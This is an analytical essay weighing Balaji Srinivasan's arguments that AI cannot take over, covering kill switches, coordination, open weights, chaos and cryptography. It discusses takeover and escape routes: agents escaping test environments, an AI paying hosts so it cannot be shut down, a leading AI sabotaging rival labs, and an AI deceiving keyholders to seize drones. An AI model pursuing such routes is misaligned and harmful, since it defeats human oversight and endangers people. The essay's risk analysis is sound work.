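Srinivasan told Labenz that "the off switch exists" and called this the core of the matter. He imagined an AI spreading like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010. Apple, Google and Microsoft can each send a software update to around a billion devices, so a few executives acting together could almost certainly kill such an AI. Even if it hid, it would still depend on chips and electricity that people supply. He said that humans can reproduce without the cooperation of lizards, but an AI cannot yet copy its own hardware without people.

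The software update is the weaker half of this argument. Large models run on servers in data centers, not on iPhones. Most of those servers use versions of Linux, and no single company can update them all. The data center operators are the ones who could shut the models off. The dependence on hardware is a better argument, and it is true today, but an AI can depend on people in general without obeying any of them.

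Srinivasan's own example supports his case only to a point. He said the closest thing we have to a program nobody can turn off is Bitcoin, which exists "because millions of humans keep it going". Bitcoin would stop if everyone quit running it. But it pays people to run it, and if one miner quits, the others share the reward, so quitting accomplishes nothing unless nearly everyone does it together. China, then home to a very large share of the world's Bitcoin mining, banned it in 2021. The network's computing power fell by about half, then recovered within months as machines started up elsewhere. Bitcoin has no intelligence or plans, yet one of the most powerful states in the world couldn't shut it down. An AI that earned money and paid its hosts would need people just as much, and might be just as hard to stop.

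The off switch that his safety argument depends on also conflicts with the rest of his politics. In the same interview he hopes for open-source AI with "no compute limits", built by technologists who answer to neither Washington nor Beijing. When Labenz remarked that it would be hard to keep AI from spreading, he said "Which is good." But if no authority can reach an AI, Apple, Google and Microsoft can't shut it down either. If those firms can shut it down, a government can order them to, and he trusts governments with almost nothing.

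*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. A rival bill would leave control of the switch to the companies. In September, California's governor told state officials to work toward a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Experts doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run across many data centers designed to avoid single points of failure, and a developer may not control all of them.

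TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments several times in 2026. In one September case, an automatic stop failed, so staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the first alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, planning to resume once it had validated its fixes and tested them further against attack. It has since built a central system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The models also stop if the system itself fails.

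This is decent evidence for Srinivasan. People turned the system off, the company halted work on its most capable models, and the switch is now much faster. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. That decision is easy when a research run has plainly misbehaved. It would be much harder if a hospital or a payments network relied on the system, or if the system gave no sign of trouble. The switch also works only on computers that OpenAI controls.

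### A thousand followers

Srinivasan thinks an AI would struggle to rule through people because of the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an owner or a general, relies on an agent who has their own interests and often knows things the principal doesn't. A chief executive and one worker can each win or lose, which gives four possible outcomes. With *n* people there are 2^*n* outcomes, or 1,024 for ten people, and in many of them some people gain by betraying the rest. A person's hand can't defect, because it lives or dies with them, and neither can a drone. But an AI with a thousand human followers has "1,000 principal agent problems", and must keep paying or persuading all of them.

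The difficulty is real, but counting outcomes doesn't measure it, because the outcomes aren't equally likely. Suppose each of 1,000 followers independently has a 10 percent chance of defecting. The chance that all of them stay loyal is 0.9^1,000, which is effectively zero. But the expected number of loyal followers is 900, and the chance of keeping at least 800 is almost 100 percent. Firms and armies constantly lose people to rivals, laziness and desertion, but they keep functioning because wages, habit and fear of punishment push most people in the same direction. Armies even get people to follow orders that put their lives at risk.

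Srinivasan himself gave a good counterexample. Three weeks before the interview, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. He attributed their unity to their shares in an $80 billion company. His formula gives 2^770 possible outcomes for a group that size, yet they settled on one within days. An AI with enough money could also use financial incentives to get people to act together.

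Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* uses the example of genocide to argue that once a ruler has control, a small part of a population can kill the rest with simple weapons. It adds that an AI in that position could give people a false reason for making the weapons. This answers both the actuator question and the coordination problem, but it assumes the AI already has control, which Srinivasan doubts. His argument works best against a secret plot, which one defector can ruin by going to the police, and does little against an AI that runs a lawful business and pays on time.

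AIs may even coordinate better than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that a handful of companies might each run a million copies of a few of their smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, and whoever controlled them wouldn't need human workers. Copies with different tasks and memories might still disagree. But a million copies of one model probably have fewer conflicting interests than a million employees, and Srinivasan's comparison between a hand and a worker supports this.

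### Nanotechnology and viruses

In some accounts of AI catastrophe, a superintelligence designs tiny self-copying machines. Srinivasan objects that the books proposing such machines are decades old and nobody has built one, so there may be an overlooked roadblock. He says invoking nanotechnology is a bit like invoking time travel. His first point is fair, and anyone whose scenario depends on these machines should explain how they could be made. The comparison with time travel goes too far because, as he says himself, cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins. Machinery on this scale can therefore exist and copy itself, though we don't know how hard it is to design a new kind. Decades of slow progress by human chemists are only weak evidence of what a better designer could do.

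He is less convincing on viruses. He says the human immune system is "really, really good" at fighting new ones because evolution shaped it for that. About forty minutes later, he blames the American and Chinese governments for "killing millions of people with novel pathogen". If he is right about where COVID-19 came from, people with ordinary laboratory tools have already overcome the defense he relies on. Even if the virus came from an animal, those millions died despite their immune systems, as did tens of millions in the 1918 influenza pandemic.

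Biosecurity researchers would add that evolution prepared us for natural diseases. Natural selection favors viruses that spread, and killing the host often hinders spread. A person or an AI designing a virus could have other goals, and our immune systems would have no experience with it. Vaccines, masks, clean air and disease monitoring would help, but somebody has to prepare them in advance.

The immune system gives Srinivasan's case some support if the claim is that AI will kill literally everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, some of them on remote islands, though hardly anyone would find that reassuring. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, made a more careful version of this case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and concluded that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". But ConsumerAffairs'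 *RAND Scientist* reports that he found pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, and that he wanted stronger safety measures without a halt to AI research.

### Open weights as a safety measure

His last and most original argument, which he called a conjecture, was that open weights would make AI safe. A model has open weights when its learned numbers are released so that anyone can run, study or alter it. With those numbers, researchers could always find some input that makes the model fail and "power down", much as optical illusions fool most human eyes.

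Research on robustness gives this some support. Researchers keep finding odd blind spots in strong AI systems, even in programs that beat the best human players at Go, and Labenz knew of no design shown to be free of them. But a few minutes earlier Srinivasan had said his intuition was that engineers could "probably robustify these systems". If they can, the magic words stop working, so the conjecture depends on an outcome he thought less likely.

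Another gap is that making a program mistake a giraffe for a dog does not stop the program from running. To stop a dangerous AI, somebody would have to find an input that disables it and get that input to every copy, including copies that had since been retrained. The method does nothing about a closed model whose weights only its developer holds. People who want to remove a model's safeguards can also study open weights as easily as people who want to defend against the model.

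Labenz agreed that openness had been good so far. Meta's release of its Llama 2 model in 2023 had helped researchers understand how such systems work, and he thought most people in AI safety would say so. "But they opposed it," Srinivasan said. Labenz replied that some had and some hadn't, and that their main worry was much stronger models that might come soon. His objection to a virus research kit in every home applies here, because developers were compressing a powerful technology until anyone could run it.

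Srinivasan answered worries about spread by saying that "if everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage". That can work for rivals, such as armies or companies, that want to avoid losing to each other. It fails for the virus kits because the danger comes from the most careless or malicious owner, and owning a kit doesn't protect you from a virus that gets out of someone else's. Whether open weights make people safer therefore depends on what a particular model can do and whether defenders can use it faster than attackers can.

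## His 2025 case for many rival AIs with built-in limits

By 2025 Srinivasan had turned his remark that nobody has an advantage if everybody has an AI into a general theory. He set it out in an essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, and in a conversation with Martin Casado and Erik Torenberg. His former firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), released the conversation as *Balaji Srinivasan* on July 28, 2025. The essay is undated, but it links to the conversation, so its current version can't be older.

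Much of the essay is practical advice for people who use AI at work. In response to fears of a takeover, Srinivasan argues that many strong AIs will restrain one another, that each will need people to direct it and check its work, and that mathematics limits what any of them can predict or break. He calls this "constrained AI", as opposed to omnipotent AI.

### Many gods instead of one

Srinivasan uses "polytheistic AI" to mean a world of many strong AIs tied to different groups. He says we already see this, because models from rival factions have converged on similar abilities and none has a huge lead. So he expects a balance of power among "human/AI fusions", with no single artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as people at nearly everything) in charge.

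In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired Altman, he had presented much the same idea as a recommendation. CoinGape's *Balaji Srinivasan Calls for Decentralized AI After Sam Altman's Termination* reports that he warned about single points of failure and said that what had happened to Altman could happen to any OpenAI customer. He wanted independent companies and decentralized technology. Customers who can't switch suppliers have reason to worry about a supplier's board suddenly firing its CEO, whether or not AI itself is ever dangerous.

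He added the religious comparison a few weeks later, on The Cognitive Revolution. Stories of AI doom, he said, are "Abrahamic rather than dharmic" or Chinese in outlook. He compared the biblical God who turns Lot's wife into a pillar of salt to the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which has the goal of making paper clips and turns everyone into them. Srinivasan thinks Western writers have unknowingly carried the single, vengeful god into their predictions. Indians, he said, are used to many gods and would find many AIs natural, while China insists on its own version of every important technology. He expected at least two AIs, from the United States and China, and more from India and other countries.

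Some people worried about AI accept part of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. But the essay is about risks he considers real. A prediction's resemblance to scripture doesn't show whether it is true.

The polytheistic picture isn't very comforting on its own terms either. Srinivasan expects a "war of the gods" and mentions Zeus and Hera, who back opposite sides at Troy in the *Iliad* while mortals die. He also writes that killer AI already exists as drones and that every country is pursuing it, so the AIs in his balance of power will be armed.

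### How far ahead is too far

His observation about competition has held up well among the models the public can use. Artificial Analysis, in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), ranked GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the two roughly tie on the benchmark index of the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 4 is also in the leading group. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. OpenAI has not kept the commanding lead that a reasonable person in 2023 could have expected it to keep.

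His argument that similar models will lead to a lasting balance of power is weaker. Critics have objected since 2023 that a leader that advanced fast enough would pull away from its rivals. Without first conquering the physical world, it could break into the other labs' computers and delete their models, or plant small errors in their training code that nobody would find for months. Its rivals would then fall further behind.

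Whether this could happen depends on how long the leader's head start is and how fast AI improves. If one lab is three months ahead and AI ability doubles every two years, the leader's AI is about 9 percent more capable, because 2^(3/24) ≈ 1.09. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable.

Evidence suggests that the pace has picked up. OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text they haven't seen, and the evaluator METR analyzed it in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026). METR calculated that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. On that measure, a three-month lead now covers as much progress as a 21-month lead did before. This is only one measure, and rivals may have sped up too. But the leading labs also have stronger unreleased models,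 so the real gap could be wider than public rankings show.

I don't think this makes a single ruling AI likely. Training a new model usually takes months, which slows any runaway loop, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. Past gains have also required ever more computing power, which suggests diminishing returns. Weaker rivals can also join forces, so an AI that could beat any one of them might still lose to five together, and the five would have strong reason to anticipate the threat. If these constraints hold, Srinivasan is right that many AIs are more likely than one.

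A world of many AIs has advantages for people. If one turns out badly, developers can study the failure and build the next one differently, whereas they would have to get a single all-powerful AI right the first time. Well-behaved AIs could also help contain a rogue one, much as a mostly law-abiding society copes with criminals, provided defense is not much harder than attack.

But a balance of power protects the powers that are part of it and can leave weaker parties exposed. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept theirs partly by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. Evenly matched AIs could likewise settle their differences in ways that harm us. Competition might also favor AIs that don't look after people, because an AI that uses some of its resources to do so has less left for growth. Over many generations, the AIs that don't could become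 dominant even if developers had started with good ones.

Srinivasan would answer that the rivals he describes are combinations of people and AI, so people would hold some of the power, but this is true only if the AI continues to need them.

### Amplified intelligence

He thinks AI will depend on people for some time, because he sees it as a tool, like the stone axe. He calls this view "amplified intelligence". In the essay he says that current agents can't set complex goals or properly check their own results. They work "middle-to-middle", with a person writing the request at the start and verifying the output at the end. He says businesses that adopt AI end up spending their money on those two steps. He concludes that "the smarter you are, the smarter the AI is."

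This describes a lot of work in 2025 well, but the conclusion about smart people is more doubtful. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that AI help made novices about a third more productive but hardly changed the productivity of the best workers. A tool can bring everyone up to roughly its own level, in which case experts gain the least.

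The medical study that Labenz raised in 2023 is a harder test. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with up to ten possible diagnoses requested for each. Two of the study's twenty American internal-medicine doctors read each case and first listed diagnoses unaided. They were then randomly assigned to revise their lists using either internet search and other references, or those tools plus the AI.

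The doctors included the right diagnosis about a third of the time unaided, 44.4 percent of the time with search, and 51.7 percent with the AI. The AI alone included it 59.1 percent of the time. These results partly support both men. The AI greatly improved the doctors' performance, as Srinivasan would predict, but doctors using it still did worse than the AI alone, by a net total of about 20 cases out of 302.

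The AI working alone got the same short instruction for every case. The doctors could ask it any follow-up questions, and asked about three per case on average, but their final lists were worse than the AI's. This counts against Srinivasan more than Labenz noticed, because if the human skill lay in prompting, the doctors' lists should have been better.

This is limited evidence about medicine, because the doctors were generalists facing rare, puzzling cases, and the AI worked from case histories that other physicians had already gathered and written up. Srinivasan replied to Labenz simply that "you're prompting it still." Someone still had to examine the patient, which fits his point that AI relies on people to sense the world and type it in.

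Labenz also answered that a developer can give a model a goal and run it in a loop, in which it plans, acts, looks at what happened and plans again without anyone typing in each step. He said the loop was easy to build, and that the agents of 2023 got stuck because the models weren't good enough.

The models have since improved. In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. People chose the problem, but software verified the proof, a task Srinivasan assigns to people.

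How much people contributed to the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof for the case with no outside force, which Terence Tao described in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026). The two experts relied heavily on AI, so their proof is a strong example of Srinivasan's idea of amplified intelligence.

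Choosing what to try next is closer to the goal-setting that he reserves for people. In "TasteVal" (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and drew conclusions from the results. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts, it got 2.3 times as much out of the same computing power. The researchers set the problems, but within them the model had better judgment than the experts about what was worth testing.

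In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found much more for people to do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard, and Fable scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused old ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, an example of what Srinivasan meant when he said AI can't check itself.

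He is still right about much office work, but wrong about some of the most demanding intellectual work. The difference seems to be how easily a machine can score the answer, since proofs and experiments give a clear result and a useful report for a colleague does not.

Even where AI needs checking, people may not check it. Srinivasan was still stressing verification in April 2026, and a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026) covers his view that AI makes things cheaper to create and more expensive to verify. But businesses try to skip expensive steps. If one of two competing firms lets its agents act without review, it will work faster and at lower cost until something goes wrong. The rivalry in the first half of his theory therefore discourages the human supervision in the second half, and he hasn't explained why firms would keep supervising.

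The same conversation covered why physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones. This is consistent with his ideas about verification, since anyone can see whether a robot has stacked the boxes, but it fits badly with his 2023 interview, in which he gave the difficulty of the physical world as a main reason not to fear AI.

### What chaos rules out

Srinivasan writes that AI "provably" can't solve chaotic, turbulent or cryptographic equations. He had already made the argument about chaos to Labenz, saying that some simple systems become unpredictable so quickly that no amount of thinking helps. He was replying to the idea that a superintelligence could think for the equivalent of a million years and then make one unbeatable move.

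In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Imagine a weather forecast in which the error doubles every day, and suppose the first measurement is off by a thousandth of what you can tolerate. The forecast stays useful for:

- doubling time × log₂(tolerable error ÷ starting error)
- 1 day × log₂(1,000) = about 10 days

If the instruments were a thousand times better, the starting error would fall to a millionth of the tolerable size. Because log₂(1,000,000) is about 20, the extra precision would extend the forecast by only 10 days. A greater intelligence might build better instruments or a better model of the atmosphere, but it would still need a thousandfold improvement for each additional 10 days.

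The mathematics is sound, and it counts against stories in which an AI foresees everything. But people face the same limit, so it gives them no advantage over the AI. A forecast can also be useful without reaching the theoretical limit. If an AI can forecast the weather nine days ahead and its opponents can forecast only six, the AI will win many contests that depend on the weather.

Most plans don't require long forecasts. A pilot flies through turbulence by constantly correcting the plane's course, without calculating where each gust will come from. Srinivasan told Labenz that people would have to react to chaotic systems "in real time", and computers are good at reacting quickly. Chaos can even make a system easier to control, because small changes have large effects. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that a well-timed nudge can sometimes keep a chaotic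 system on a chosen path.

The Navier–Stokes proof bears on his mention of turbulence because those equations govern turbulent flow, but the agents didn't refute him. Proving that infinite speeds can occur is different from predicting where a particular whirlpool will be next week. However, a limit on forecasting is weak evidence of how well an AI can understand a system, and the phrase "can't solve" doesn't distinguish between forecasting and understanding.

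### What cryptography rests on

The cryptographic argument has more practical force. A digital signature relies on two numbers, a private key that only the signer knows and a public key that lets everyone else check the signature. Srinivasan says AI can fake a photograph of you but can't fake your signature without your private key. He expects drones to have private keys too, so that no single AI could seize all of them. He also wants cryptographic records to help people tell real material from fake, a subject he returned to in a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026). A signature on a picture is useful because it proves who vouched for it, though it doesn't prove that the picture is genuine.

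"Provably" is the wrong word here. The signatures that protect Bitcoin and most of the internet rely on problems that mathematicians believe to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers, but nobody has ruled out a fast way to solve them. Some ciphers are provably unbreakable, such as those that use a random key as long as the message and never reuse it.

Srinivasan partly conceded this in 2023, when he said that some of his argument would break down "if somebody proves P equals NP". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. If the two were the same, an efficient method for forging signatures would exist. But a proof that they differ wouldn't be enough to secure his argument, because it would show that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, while a cipher needs its particular problem to be hard nearly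 every time. His mathematical limits on AI therefore partly depend on the assumption that nobody will find a shortcut, and AI is now very good at finding shortcuts.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography. Lattice systems hide a secret in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting them because they should resist quantum computers, which could break many older systems. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might need 2^1,000 steps, or about 10^301. A quasi-polynomial method might need 1,000^(log₂ 1,000) steps, or about 10^30, which is still enormous.

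The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. In "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography" (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They expect the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue moving to the new systems. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

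These results do not yet refute Srinivasan's practical claim, but they weaken his theoretical one, because an AI found a better attack on a problem that human experts had studied for years. The Record's "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026) also reported separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster switch because of these discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

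Srinivasan told Labenz that cryptocurrency had solved the old problem of getting people to look after their private keys, since anyone careless with a key loses money. But a thief may be able to trick the keyholder instead of breaking the cryptography. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by changing what its staff saw on their screens, so that the staff approved the transfer with valid keys. An AI that is good at deception could trick whoever holds the keys to a fleet of drones in the same way, and an AI that manages the fleet may already have the keys.

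Srinivasan adds that someone may overcome the limits he describes. They might do it, he suggests, by unifying the probabilistic, intuitive style of today's AI with the strict logic at which computers have always excelled. He called this an open research problem, and developers have since made considerable progress on it in mathematics. Claude produced the lattice proofs, and Lean, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, checked them step by step. No equivalent program exists for checking a business plan or a foreign policy.
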